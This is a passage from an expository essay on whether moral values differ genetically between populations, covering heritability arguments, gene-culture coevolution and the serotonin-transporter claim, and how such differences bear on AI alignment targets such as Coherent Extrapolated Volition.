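*Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (Wild, Fobi and Möhring, 2025) reports results from the questionnaire for 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana. The data supported the six foundations well but gave only weak support for grouping them as individualising and binding. Zakharin and Bates's heritability estimate of 66% for binding concerns may therefore describe something that isn't a single trait in Ghana. The trainees all attended one university and answered in English, so the result might be different among Ghanaians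 with less schooling. Wild and colleagues add that there is little evidence of measurement invariance for morality questionnaires in general.

Political views are even harder to compare. In Western countries, people who want stricter sexual morals also tend to want lower taxes. Van Leeuwen and colleagues cite evidence that elsewhere the correlation between social and economic conservatism is often close to zero or negative. In those places, a "conservatism" score that adds the two together would mean little. The wording of questions can also skew comparisons, since people may answer differently about loyalty to their country and loyalty to their trade union.

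People may also rate themselves against those around them. A Dutch woman who goes to church twice a month may consider herself traditional, while a Pakistani woman with the same habits may not, which would hide a real difference between their countries. Fischer and Schwartz checked for this effect and for national differences in how people use rating scales, and concluded that neither explained their results.

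These problems make small gaps between countries hard to interpret, but they are unlikely to explain the largest ones. A difference between 1.63 and 6.69 on a ten-point scale is too big to result from a clumsy translation, particularly on questions as concrete as those about divorce or abortion.

### Lewontin's argument

Attitudes to sex are among the most heritable within countries and also differ most between them. It doesn't follow that the differences between countries are genetic as well. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why in 1970, in a reply to the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who had argued that high heritability within groups made a genetic explanation of racial differences in school achievement more likely.

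Suppose a farmer sows two handfuls of genetically varied seed corn from the same sack, one in a plot with rich soil and the other in a plot with poor soil, and keeps conditions within each plot perfectly uniform. Within a plot, plants differ in height only because their genes differ, so the heritability of height is 100%. But the plants in the rich plot are taller on average, and this difference is entirely due to the soil, because both handfuls came from the same sack.

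The behaviour geneticist John DeFries objected that this was a special case. He derived a formula linking heritability between groups (h²B) to heritability within them (h²W):

h²B ≈ h²W × (1 − t)r ÷ ((1 − r)t)

Here t is the share of the variance in the trait that lies between the groups, and r is the corresponding share of the genetic variance. Because nobody knows r, the formula cannot be used to infer heritability between groups from heritability within them. With t at .06, as in the example of two populations, and h²W at .34, an r of .01 gives a between-group heritability of about 5%, while an r of .15 gives about 94%.

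Schraiber and Edge (2024), in *Heritability within groups is uninformative about differences among groups*, proved that Lewontin's point is general. For two groups, they write the between-group heritability as

h²B = δG² ÷ (δG + δE)²

where δG is the part of the gap between the averages that is due to genes and δE is the part due to environment. Heritability within the groups doesn't appear in this formula at all. The table applies it to the five-point gap in traditional values.

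| Genetic part | Environmental part | Gap | Between-group heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | 5 | 0 |
| +5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| −5 | +10 | 5 | 1 |
| +10 | −5 | 5 | 4 |

The second and third rows have the same between-group heritability, but in the third, genes make the more traditional population less traditional, and its environment more than offsets this. So even someone who knew the correct figure could not tell from it which population's genes made it more traditional. The last row shows that this "heritability" can also exceed 100%.

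Studying people of mixed ancestry doesn't solve the problem either. If people with more ancestry from one population score higher on some trait, the cause could be their genes or the way others treat them. Schraiber and Edge give the example of African Americans, who may be treated differently depending on their skin colour, even within one family.

The argument does not rule out genetic causes for average differences between populations. Plant breeders can test whether a difference between two kinds of seed is genetic by growing both in the same soil, but nobody can raise random samples of Dutch and Pakistani children in identical surroundings. Premise 2 of the diversity argument therefore concerns only differences within populations, and does not support the claim that people in Pakistan and the Netherlands disagree about divorce because of their genes.

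### Why polygenic scores don't repair the inference

Schraiber and Edge warn that attempts to explain group differences by comparing polygenic scores are "fraught with difficulties". In such a comparison, researchers would use DNA to calculate everyone's polygenic score for, say, religiousness, and compare the averages of two populations to try to measure the genetic part of the difference directly.

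Small errors in estimated effects can add up when a score combines many variants. An estimated effect can include the influence of region or upbringing, as the section on DNA evidence explained. Suppose a score uses 2,000 variants, each 5 percentage points more common in the north than in the south. Everyone has two copies of each position, so northerners have on average 0.1 more copies of each variant than southerners. If every estimated effect is too high by 0.001 standard deviations, the northern average will be too high relative to the southern average by 2,000 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.2 standard deviations.

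Something similar happened with height, which is far easier to measure than religiousness. Early scores indicated a marked genetic difference between northern and southern Europeans. In 2019 two teams, led by Berg and by Sohail, recalculated the scores with data from the UK Biobank, whose participants had more uniform ancestry, and much of the difference disappeared.

Estimates from siblings reduce this error but leave other problems. Most variants in a score don't affect the trait themselves but tend to be inherited with one that does, and this link can be weaker or absent in people of different ancestry. Studies of Europeans also mostly find variants that are common in Europe and miss those common only elsewhere.

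Finally, a genetic effect may depend on surroundings, as it did for Ahlskog's Swedish twins. If its direction can change within one parish, we can't use a score developed in Britain to infer what the same variants do in Pakistan.

### Shared rules and different rankings

People everywhere may approve of the seven cooperative rules, which include loyalty, fairness and respect for property, but disagree about which matters more when two of them conflict. For example, a man who gives a job to his brother helps his family but is unfair to the other candidates. An AI that followed the seven rules therefore might not suit everyone, and the rules are weaker evidence against premise 1 than they first seem. Seven rules can conflict in 21 pairs and can be ranked in 5,040 ways. Two people who accept all seven but rank them in opposite orders would disagree about all 21 conflicts.

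Fischer and Schwartz's results suggest that actual rankings are much more alike than that. Visitors to the Moral Machine from most countries also agreed that a car should spare more lives rather than fewer, and differed mainly in how much weight they gave to other things, such as youth. Within Western countries, van Leeuwen and colleagues found that, of the seven rules, only deference to superiors was consistently related to conservatism. People who agree on abstract rules therefore do rank them differently, but much of the disagreement seems to concern obedience and conformity, along with sex and religion, which the list of seven leaves out.

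Questionnaires that list values may also make people look more alike than they are, because people can agree that all the listed values are good. *Are virtues national, supranational, or universal?* cites a study in which people from seven cultures named the qualities of a good person in their own words, and their lists overlapped by only about 10%. Some of that difference must come from vocabulary. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* found that people could usually tell which value an example from another country was meant to illustrate, and that the examples varied more within countries than between them.

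Premise 1 is well supported, and it doesn't depend on distant or unusual societies. If 10% of the variance in a moral value lies between countries, the typical gap between two people from different countries is only about 5% larger than the gap between two people from the same country. For sexuality, where 31% of the variance lies between countries, it is about 20% larger. If a company built a separate AI for every country, each following the average values of its citizens, the AIs would still not capture about 90% of the variation in the first example and 69% of the variation for sexuality.

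## How genes and culture evolved together

People in different countries approve of much the same rules but differ over sex, religion and obedience. Gene-culture coevolution, in which culture changes the selection on genes and genes change what culture people learn, could in principle explain both the agreement and the differences. But the case that it gave all humans a capacity for morality is much stronger than the case that it gave different peoples different values.

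### Milk digestion

The best-established example is the ability to digest milk as an adult. Human babies make lactase, an enzyme that breaks down the main sugar in milk, but like other mammals they normally stop making it around weaning. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* estimates that roughly a third of people today can drink milk throughout life. In the rest, milk tends to cause cramps, bloating or diarrhoea.

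The process began with a cultural change, when people started keeping animals for milk and taught their children to do the same. Some adults had a gene variant that kept them producing lactase, so they got more nourishment from milk and had more surviving children, and the variant spread. As more people could digest milk, keeping dairy animals became more worthwhile, which changed the culture again.

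Ancient DNA supports this order of events in Europe. *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* (Itan, Powell and colleagues, 2009) reports that the European variant was very rare or absent among the early farmers of central Europe and later came under strong selection. African herders have a different variant with the same effect, according to *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, so dairying seems to have led the same trait to evolve more than once.

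A little arithmetic shows how fast this can happen. If each copy of a variant leaves a fraction s more copies of itself than the alternative does, then

odds after n generations = starting odds × (1 + s)ⁿ

where the odds are the variant's frequency divided by that of the alternative. With s at 5%, a variant goes from 1% to 50% in about 94 generations, or some 2,400 years. Without milk, s would be about zero and the variant would not spread.

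Even this example is not fully understood. Kasser, Lala and colleagues (2025), in *Not by Selection Alone*, cite evidence that selection for the variant does not correlate with how much milk people used. Some populations solved the problem culturally, by fermenting milk into yogurt, which contains less lactose. *Ancient proteins provide evidence of dairy consumption in eastern Africa* adds that it is still unclear whether milk drinking drove the selection or people took up milk because a few of them could already digest it.

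### Norms and punishment

The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson have proposed that social norms shaped the genetic evolution of the human mind, much as dairying shaped the evolution of milk digestion. Groups accumulated rules about matters such as sharing meat and choosing a spouse. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* explains that these rules themselves evolved because they varied, people learned them from others, and some spread more than others. People who broke them lost friends, partners and sometimes their lives. Those who learned the local rules quickly and felt ashamed of breaking them would have left more children. As people became better at learning norms, groups could enforce more demanding ones, which strengthened this selection.

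Even mild punishment for breaking norms could have been enough to spread genetic variants that helped people learn them. If such a variant left 1% more copies of itself in each generation, its frequency would rise from 1% to 99% in about 920 generations, or 23,000 years, a small fraction of the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed.

The proposal also explains why norms differ so much. Boyd and Richerson argued in 1992 that punishment can stabilise cooperation "or anything else". If villagers punish anyone who eats with the left hand, and also anyone who fails to punish left-handed eaters, everyone does best to comply, even if the rule is pointless. On this account, people inherit a readiness to learn norms, much as they inherit a readiness to learn a language but not Finnish or Japanese in particular.

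The evidence that people evolved to learn norms is less direct than the evidence that some evolved to digest milk. Skeletons don't preserve emotions such as shame, and there is no population without norms for comparison. But every known society has norms, and children learn them early. Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues found in 2008 that three-year-olds who had just learned an arbitrary game protested when a puppet played it wrongly. A sceptic could answer that children learn to do this from being corrected themselves. The capacity to learn norms is clearly universal, but how it evolved is still partly conjecture.

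Milk digestion differs between populations, so it is reasonable to ask whether moral psychology does too. Lala and Feldman (2024), in *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, point out that most research on gene-culture coevolution is about tendencies all humans share, such as conformity, teaching and cooperation. About 93% of human genetic variation lies within populations and only 4% between continents. Even the genetic variants for digesting milk don't follow racial lines. They are common in northern Europe and East Africa but rare in other parts of both continents.

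It is also harder for selection to change people's values than their ability to digest milk. One variant with a large effect is enough to keep the body making lactase into adulthood, whereas values seem to depend on a great many variants with tiny effects. For selection to make two peoples genetically different in their values, their norms would have to differ in the same direction for a very long time, and norms can change within decades.

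In 1981 Charles Lumsden and Edward Wilson argued that culture could amplify small genetic differences into large differences between societies. Lala and Feldman reply that this result depended on two assumptions that researchers have since rejected: that genes strongly bias which customs people adopt, and that customs pass only weakly from one generation to the next.

### The serotonin-transporter claim

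The best-known attempt to link a gene to differences in values between peoples concerns the serotonin transporter, a protein that clears the signalling chemical serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. Its gene has a short and a long version, and early studies linked the short one to anxiety and to depression under stress. *Culture–gene coevolution of individualism–collectivism and the serotonin transporter gene* (Chiao and Blizinsky, 2009) used data on 50,135 people in 29 countries. The short version was more common in collectivist countries, which value social harmony over self-expression, with a correlation of .70. In typical East Asian samples, 70% to 80% of people carry the short version, compared with 40% to 45% in European ones.

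Chiao and Blizinsky propose that where infectious disease was common, collectivist norms such as conformity helped to contain it. In their account, the short version of the serotonin transporter gene spread because it suited people to such cultures, for instance by making them quick to notice another person's anger, and mutual support protected anxious carriers from depression. This would explain why East Asian countries report less depression although more of their people carry the supposed risk variant.

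Mrazek, Chiao and colleagues (2013), in *The role of culture–gene coevolution in morality judgment*, extended the idea to morality. Across 21 countries, the short version was more common where societies enforced their norms strictly (r = .65). Across 19 of these countries, people were less willing to call acts such as divorce, abortion and cheating on taxes justifiable where the short version was more common (r = −.49). The researchers used one-tailed tests, which halve the p-value of a result in the predicted direction. The data supported their causal model when they used a combined measure of threats that included famine, natural disasters and war, but not when they used the prevalence of disease, on which the earlier explanation had relied.

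Countries are not independent observations. China, Japan, Korea and Taiwan share much of their ancestry and cultural history, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated countries would be. Chiao and Blizinsky controlled for wealth, inequality and disease, but not for shared ancestry. Across 21 populations in Eurasia and Africa, the frequency of the short version of the gene correlates at .82 with a measure of general ancestry based on DNA markers that probably have no effect on behaviour. Four of the 68 marker variants behind that measure correlate with collectivism more strongly than the short version does. *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents* reproduced Chiao and Blizinsky's result, and the gene remained a significant predictor after the analysis allowed for migration, so the correlation is real. But with so few independent peoples, many genes and customs will be correlated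 by historical accident.

The evidence for the gene's supposed effect on individuals is weaker. In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019), Richard Border, Matthew Keller and colleagues tested 18 much-studied "depression genes", including this one, in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They found no clear effect of any of the genes, alone or combined with stresses such as childhood abuse, and concluded that the earlier findings were probably false positives. As Keller says in the University of Colorado's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019), depression is still heritable, but through many variants that each have a tiny effect.

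Even if the gene had a large effect, it would explain very little of the difference in collectivism between East Asians and Europeans. Suppose carrying the short version made a person 0.1 standard deviations more collectivist, which would be very large for one common variant. If 75% of East Asians and 42.5% of Europeans carry it, the expected gap between the two averages is (.75 − .425) × 0.1, or about 0.03 standard deviations.

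*Genetic predictors of cultural values variation between societies* still defends the claim, arguing that the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance because it recurs in threatening regions isolated from each other. The gene has probably been under selection. In *Molecular Signatures of Natural Selection for Polymorphic Genes*, Taub and Page (2016) reviewed the evidence of selection on a set of genes involved in the brain's use of serotonin and dopamine, and this was the only one for which several studies agreed. Selection seems to have begun 20,000 to 25,000 years ago in East Asia and possibly in Europe, but nobody knows which trait it favoured. The favoured stretch of DNA combines the short version, which studies link to lower gene activity, with another variant that they link to higher activity. Selection may even have acted on a neighbouring gene.

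### Kinship and the medieval Church

In 2019 Jonathan Schulz, Henrich and colleagues offered a cultural explanation for some of the same differences. The medieval Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, banned marriage between cousins, at one time even sixth cousins, and discouraged other practices that held clans together. Schulz and colleagues argue that people who could no longer rely on large kin networks lived in smaller households, moved more and had to deal with strangers, and that over centuries this made them more individualistic, less conformist and more willing to trust people outside the family.

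The researchers compared 24 psychological measures with the strength of traditional kinship ties and the number of centuries a population spent under the Western Church. The expected pattern appeared across countries, across regions within Europe, and among immigrants' children who grew up in the same European country but whose parents came from different places. The last comparison holds schools and laws roughly constant, which suggests that families pass the differences on. But it can't show that they do so through culture, because parents also pass on their genes.

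Differences between European regions are better evidence for a cultural cause, since neighbouring regions have similar ancestry. But regions that joined the Church early often also had more towns and trade, or a longer history of Roman rule. Historians have questioned how far early medieval priests could enforce marriage bans among peasants, and whether small households had other origins. Regions, like countries, are also not independent of one another. The timing doesn't rule out genes either, since a thousand years is about 40 generations, long enough for weak selection to shift a heritable trait slightly.

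I would be wrong to treat the two accounts as equally well supported, however.

Historians can date the Church's bans and trace them from region to region, so the kinship account has a documented cause. The serotonin account depends on a psychological effect that large studies have failed to find.

### How culture sets heritability

Culture can also change the heritability of a trait. More uniform schools and media reduce environmental variance, which raises heritability without changing anyone's genes. If genetic variance is 1, for example, cutting environmental variance from 2 to 0.5 raises heritability from .33 to .67. Behaviour geneticists have long known this, but Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna add in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability* that culture itself evolves in partly predictable directions, so researchers should be able to predict some changes in heritability.

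Uchiyama and colleagues' main example is skin cancer. Among people in a sunny country who don't use sunscreen, genes for skin colour make a large difference to the risk. Sunscreen masks that difference, while tanning salons would expose it. Since hardly anyone wants cancer, protective habits should spread and the heritability of skin cancer should fall, although they knew of no study that had tested this.

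A uniform culture can therefore raise or lower heritability. A strict religious state might give every child the same upbringing, cutting environmental variance from 2 to 0.5, but also punish anyone who departs from orthodoxy. If the punishment halves the effect of every relevant gene, genetic variance falls from 1 to 0.25, because variance depends on the square of the effects. Heritability is then 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.5), or .33, the same as before.

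Waring, Wood and Xue (2021), in *Culture is Reducing Genetic Heritability and Superseding Genetic Adaptation*, expect culture to replace genes as the main way humans adapt. Shuker and Dickins (2022), in *Measuring heritability*, accept that culture affects heritability estimates but doubt that researchers should ever hope for estimates that generalise. For values, even the direction of change is hard to predict, because people disagree about whether a trait like devoutness should be avoided, while nearly everyone wants to avoid skin cancer.

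### Why heritable differences persist

Values are still moderately heritable, which is unexpected if they affect how many children people have. In that case, selection should gradually remove the genetic differences behind them, as the most successful variants spread and the others disappear.

Perhaps the differences had no effect on reproduction (neutrality). Variants would then become more or less common by chance, a process called drift, which removes variation slowly. Geneticists estimate that human genetic variation has drifted as fast as it would in a population of about 10,000 breeding people. Even at that size, drift would take almost 14,000 generations, or about 350,000 years, to remove half the variation at a neutral position, and new mutations would replace some of it. But it is hard to believe that attitudes to sex and religion never affected family size.

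Under mutation-selection balance, harmful mutations arise about as fast as selection removes them. The expected frequency of a harmful variant is roughly the mutation rate divided by the strength of selection against it. If a mutation arises once in 100,000 births and reduces its carriers' number of offspring by 1%, its frequency settles at about 0.1%. Thousands of such variants could together produce a lot of variation. Taub and Page consider their findings broadly consistent with this explanation for personality and mental illness. But it predicts a large role for rare variants, and in Wainschtein and colleagues' whole-genome study of other traits, common variants accounted for over three times as much heritability as rare ones. The explanation is also hard to apply to values, since nobody has shown that harmful mutations make people either more traditional or less traditional.

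With frequency-dependent selection, a type does well while it is rare. In the hawk-dove game, the standard illustration, hawks fight over food and doves share it or retreat. If the food is worth 2 points and an injury loses a hawk 5, the population settles at 40% hawks, where both types gain an average of 0.6 points per encounter. Cheats might similarly prosper in a trusting village until they become so common that people do better by being wary. But the same balance would result if everyone had the same genes and behaved like a hawk 40% of the time, so the game doesn't show that the types must be hereditary.

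Changing conditions could also preserve variation. *On the evolution of the serotonin transporter linked polymorphic region (5-HTTLPR)* suggests that vigilant primates do better when social competition is unusually intense and others do better in ordinary times. Even when conditions fluctuate, however, the variant with the better long-run average fitness will usually replace the others unless variants tend to spread when they are rare.

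Fieder and Huber (2018), in *Political Attitude and Fertility*, looked for present-day selection on political views using data on 152,380 people over 40 from 100 countries. Overall, people on the far left and far right had more children than moderates, especially those on the far right. They suggest that selection may have kept both outlooks in the population. But political position explained only 0.15% of the variation in the overall model, and 70 of the countries showed no significant link. An advantage for both extremes would preserve them only if each side did better when it was rare, which the study did not test. Family sizes in an age of contraception are also a poor guide to the distant past.

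DNA can sometimes show which process was at work. According to Taub and Page, selection that keeps several variants in a population leaves a distinctive pattern, but only after about 500,000 years. Researchers scanning the genome have found such patterns near immune genes, but Taub and Page found no clear case among the serotonin and dopamine genes. Selection spread thinly over thousands of variants would be much harder to detect, and researchers don't yet know which variants affect values, so they can't choose between the four explanations.

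### A model of several moralities

In *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, Avataneo, Norman and Persico (2025) asked whether different moral principles could survive selection together. In their model, people meet at random and either cooperate or defect. The payoffs stand for reproductive success, but each player also gets a psychological reward for following a moral principle. Care rewards the choice that leaves the other player best off, while fairness rewards the one that makes the payoffs most equal.

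In one of their games, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets −1. With strong enough rewards, a caring player always cooperates and a fair player copies the partner. When they meet, both cooperate and get 2, so neither has an advantage. Fairness is stable in every game, but care is not, because defectors in a prisoner's dilemma would exploit anyone who always cooperated.

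All five moral foundations are stable in at least some games, and every game has at least two stable principles. Earlier models based on individual selection predicted that everyone would end up equally moral along a single dimension. The new model shows that moral differences can persist under selection, but it doesn't show that they are genetic, since children could also learn the principles. Any mixture of stable principles is also stable, so nothing returns a population to a particular mix. In that respect the model resembles neutrality more than the hawk-dove game.

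Some of the model's definitions are also debatable. It defines authority as a wish to be better off than the other player, and Avataneo and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out deference to superiors. The basic version also assumes that players can see each other's motives.

### Universal mechanisms with varying settings

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in 1990 that genetic differences between people must be fairly shallow. A complex adaptation such as the eye needs many genes that work together, and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. If a mental mechanism needs a particular version of each of 20 genes, and each version has a frequency of 50%, only about one person in a million will have the full set. At a frequency of 90%, about 12% of people will have it, and at 99%, about 82% will. A mechanism that needs so many gene versions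 can therefore become common only if nearly everyone has nearly all of them.

Under this argument, people can share a mechanism but differ in its settings. For example, everyone may have a mechanism for detecting cheats, but some people may need less evidence than others to become suspicious. Genes can affect such settings, and so can experience, just as a summer outdoors darkens skin.

Tooby and Cosmides's rule has exceptions. Males and females differ in complex ways because a genetic switch activates different parts of a design that both sexes carry. The ruff, a wading bird, has three hereditary types of male that court differently. The genes behind these differences sit in a large block that has flipped around on the chromosome, so reproduction rarely breaks it up. Nobody has found anything comparable for human values, and the many tiny effects that genetic studies usually find look more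 like different settings of a shared design.

Shallow genetic differences can still produce serious disagreement. In the case of the man who could give his brother a job, if loyalty and fairness are otherwise evenly matched, someone who gives loyalty 55% of the weight and someone who gives it 45% will make opposite choices.

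## Whether reflection would bring people to agree

Premise 3 of the diversity argument is that inherited differences in values, such as a slightly greater weight on loyalty, would survive reflection. No study can fully test this, but some proposed alignment targets depend on what people would want if they knew every relevant fact and had unlimited time to think. The best known is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in a 2004 paper of that name.

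### What CEV extrapolates

Yudkowsky's first example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is actually in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. An AI that followed CEV would estimate a volition for everyone alive, changing people in four ways:

- They would know more, as in Fred's case.
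- They would think faster and better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might prefer a simpler method after another week's thought.
- They would be closer to the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified at himself once it faded. Killing Steve is then not part of his volition.
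- They would have grown up further together, arguing with each other and learning from each other.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. Knowledge is only one of these four conditions, so people might agree under CEV even if learning all the facts left them as divided as before.

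Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting point, which people's extrapolated wishes could replace with something better. His text includes a joke about CEV becoming obsolete almost at once, which is sometimes repeated as if he meant it seriously. The joke is about having confused two purposes: finding out what people want and providing a permanent arrangement for them to live under. In a paper also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Tarleton (2010) still presented the idea as an alternative to programming a particular moral theory into an AI.

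### What the AI does when wishes conflict

"Coherent" describes the wishes that the AI may act on, and isn't a prediction that people will agree. In the 2004 text, a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused wish held by 60%, and the AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to make a specific thing happen. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI would call a programmer or shut down. Yudkowsky accepts that there may be nothing humanity wants in this sense, and warns programmers not to force an answer.

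A later statement of the view, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, says that nearly everyone, after reflection, would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, but that they might never agree on the best pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent the paperclip outcome and leave the toppings alone. In a remark that appears on the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page, Yudkowsky adds that where reflection could lead to several conclusions, the AI should keep acceptable routes open and not choose between them. Arbital also calls it unlikely that all humans have the same implicit moral questions, so two people may expect their extrapolated wishes to differ. Premise 3 could therefore be true without ruling out CEV, but the AI would have less agreement to act on.

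Pizza is an easy case because people can each eat their own. As one commenter on the Arbital page pointed out, many people also have preferences about the world beyond their own lives. Someone who thinks abortion is killing wants nobody to have one. If the AI doesn't intervene, existing laws and governments will settle the question, which will suit some people much better than others. A superintelligent AI could hardly avoid affecting abortion anyway, for instance by inventing better contraception.

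*SIAI CV critique*, an early reply to the proposal, raises the concern that after the first AI shuts down, somebody else might build a superintelligence by another method.

People might also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky considers a world in which 80% of people remain selfish after reflection and outvote the other 20%. The only safeguard the 2004 text offers is a "Last Judge", who could look at the result and stop it but not change it. The Arbital version adds a vote based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. If the vote goes against the result, the AI tries again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, describes a tendency in debates about AI risk to distrust even other humans' values on reflection. People can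 have this distrust while expecting reflection to improve their own values.

### The appeal to a shared psychology

Yudkowsky expects some agreement because many disputes come from factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. Hatreds also tend to cancel out. Catholics and Protestants in Belfast who hated each other wanted opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King wished everyone well, so their wishes add up. But hatreds cancel out only when they are about equally strong, so if 95% of a country despises the other 5%, most of the hatred remains.

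In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Yudkowsky makes the same evolutionary argument as Tooby and Cosmides, that complex mental machinery must be nearly universal. A shared design makes two humans more likely to agree than a human and an alien, but it is much weaker evidence that two humans who already disagree will come to agree. One reader, Z. M. Davis, objected that what all people have in common can't settle a dispute between them, because humans can hold either position. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't written the essay to prepare for an argument that humans share an objective morality.

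Yudkowsky gives a fuller account of disagreement in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, also from 2008, which treats a person's morality as something like a calculation whose result the person may not know. If Bob thinks abortion is wrong and Sally disagrees, Bob may have false beliefs about what a foetus can sense, be confused about consciousness, or still be influenced by a Christian upbringing that he no longer accepts as a good reason. If Bob and Sally would reach the same answer after each had corrected such errors, at least one of them is mistaken now. If they would still disagree, they are following different standards, and both are wrong to think they are arguing about the same question.

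Yudkowsky considers this last possibility an extreme claim to make about a fellow human. That is sensible advice on how to argue, because people give up on each other too easily, but it isn't evidence that Bob and Sally would agree. Another reader pointed out that human differences come in degrees, and asked which data had made Yudkowsky so confident that people's moral calculations are alike.

### Two pairs with the same information

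Two imagined cases show how a heritable disagreement could disappear or persist. In the first, Anna and Ben's town has to decide whether to take in a group of refugees. Both give the help a value of +10 and a serious rise in crime a value of −100. Anna has inherited a tendency to see strangers as threatening and puts the chance of such a rise at 20%, while Ben puts it at 4%:

Anna: 10 − (0.20 × 100) = −10

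Ben: 10 − (0.04 × 100) = +6

Anna votes against and Ben votes in favour. They then study good evidence from similar towns, which puts the chance at 3%. Both now get +7 and vote in favour. Their disagreement was partly genetic, but the evidence still resolved it because Anna's genes had affected her estimate of the danger, not how much she cared about refugees or crime.

In the second case, Carl and Dana have to spend a legacy. It can pay for an operation for their cousin, or for the same operation for two strangers abroad, where it is cheaper. They agree about every fact. Each gives relatives a weight of w and strangers a weight of 1 − w, so the cousin's operation is worth w and the strangers' operations are worth 2(1 − w). Carl's w is .75 and Dana's is .60:

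Carl: .75 for the cousin, .50 for the strangers

Dana: .60 for the cousin, .80 for the strangers

No further fact about the operations will make Carl and Dana agree. Reflection still might, if Carl came to see his loyalty as a bias or Dana her impartiality as coldness. But suppose each hears every argument, understands where their own leaning came from and still endorses it. Then, if the difference between their weights is partly genetic, premise 3 is true of them.

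In the comments on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, a person who avoided steak because cows might feel pain and fear death asked others whether brain scans or behavioural experiments could bring them to agree. One replied that they already accepted those facts and still thought eating steak was a good idea. Neither had reflected for nearly as long as CEV would require, so the exchange is only weak evidence that people would still disagree after reflection.

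*Convergence and Compromise* accepts that much apparent moral disagreement is about facts, and that people with very different worldviews value health, wealth and autonomy, but it argues that this is a poor reason to expect convergence. That doubt seems justified, because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. For example, a monk and a banker can both want long lives but disagree about how to spend them.

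### What evidence could tell the cases apart

A twin study could give the same heritability estimate whether genes affect people's beliefs or their priorities, because the estimate uses only the resemblance between twins. Suppose genes affect views on admitting refugees only through factual beliefs, and views on helping strangers before relatives only through priorities. Suppose also that twins show the same correlations on both questions, so that the estimated heritability of each is .34. Information would still remove all the genetic disagreement about refugees and none of the genetic disagreement about relatives.

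Measuring heritability again after everyone had reflected wouldn't show whether reflection had brought people closer to agreement. Suppose the variance in opinions starts at 100, of which 34 is genetic, with 20 coming from inherited differences in factual belief and 14 from inherited differences in priorities. If full information removes the 20 and cuts the non-genetic variance from 66 to 20, total variance falls to 34, of which 14 is genetic. Heritability therefore rises from 34% to about 41%, even though people disagree less than before.

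| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic variance | 34 | 14 |
| Non-genetic variance | 66 | 20 |
| Total variance | 100 | 34 |
| Heritability | .34 | .41 |

Heritability has risen, but people disagree far less than before, and the genetic part of their disagreement has fallen by more than half. Premise 3 depends on how much genetic disagreement remains, which heritability doesn't measure.

A better study would ask several thousand pairs of twins what they expect a policy to do and whether they support it, give them all the same evidence and time to discuss it, and repeat the questions months later. If their beliefs about the policy's effects converged and their opinions of it did too, most of the twins would be like Anna and Ben. If only their beliefs converged, more of them would be like Carl and Dana. The researchers would need to check that people had really accepted the evidence,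 because someone who claimed to accept it out of politeness would look like Carl. They would also need to collect answers privately, because someone who gave in to the group would look like Anna.

Questions that fix the facts in advance are a quicker way to test whether people would still disagree if they agreed on the facts. Smith and Hatemi gave Australian twins moral dilemmas of this kind, and the answers were heritable. So were answers to Bates's questions about impartial concern for strangers. This is some evidence that people inherit different priorities and not just different beliefs. But respondents may not accept the facts they are given (many people doubt that a man's body would stop a tram), and a few minutes with a questionnaire doesn't show what they would think after reflection. People like Carl and Dana probably exist, but nobody knows how many there are or which public questions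 divide them.

Reflection might also fail to give one person a single answer. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases in which a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, and thinks that different possible future versions of Fred would probably design different AIs. If Carl's conclusions depend on which book he reads first, two versions of Carl could end up disagreeing as much as Carl and Dana do. People would then still disagree after reflection, but genetic differences might explain little of the disagreement.

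### Evolved psychology as the target

One proposed replacement for CEV defines "human values" as the preferences that evolution gave our species and has AI systems identify them through evolutionary psychology. Supporters like this definition because scientists can study those preferences and nobody has to settle moral philosophy first. They admit that evolutionary psychology is immature and that many of its explanations are so far only plausible stories.

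Supporters also concede that evolved moral intuitions rank only some outcomes. The legacy shows why. Suppose everyone has the same evolved concern for relatives and strangers, but w varies from .4 to .8. If the money could help n strangers instead of one cousin, a person would choose the cousin only if

w > n ÷ (n + 1)

The threshold is .83 with five strangers, which is above everyone's w, so everyone would choose the strangers. It is .67 with two strangers, and people would split. People who share a nature but have different values of w would therefore agree on some questions and disagree on others. Supporters say much the same about real cases, arguing that human intuitions clearly rule out an AI killing everyone but are compatible with a range of balances between individual freedom and social cohesion.

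An AI could use the average setting for the rest, but evolutionary psychology doesn't justify giving the average authority over people who differ from it. A supporter might answer that the settings follow a shared rule, such as that people who grow up in dangerous times put more weight on cohesion. That rule would explain why a woman who grew up during a war values order more than her grandson does, but an AI couldn't use it to decide which of them to side with on a new policing law.

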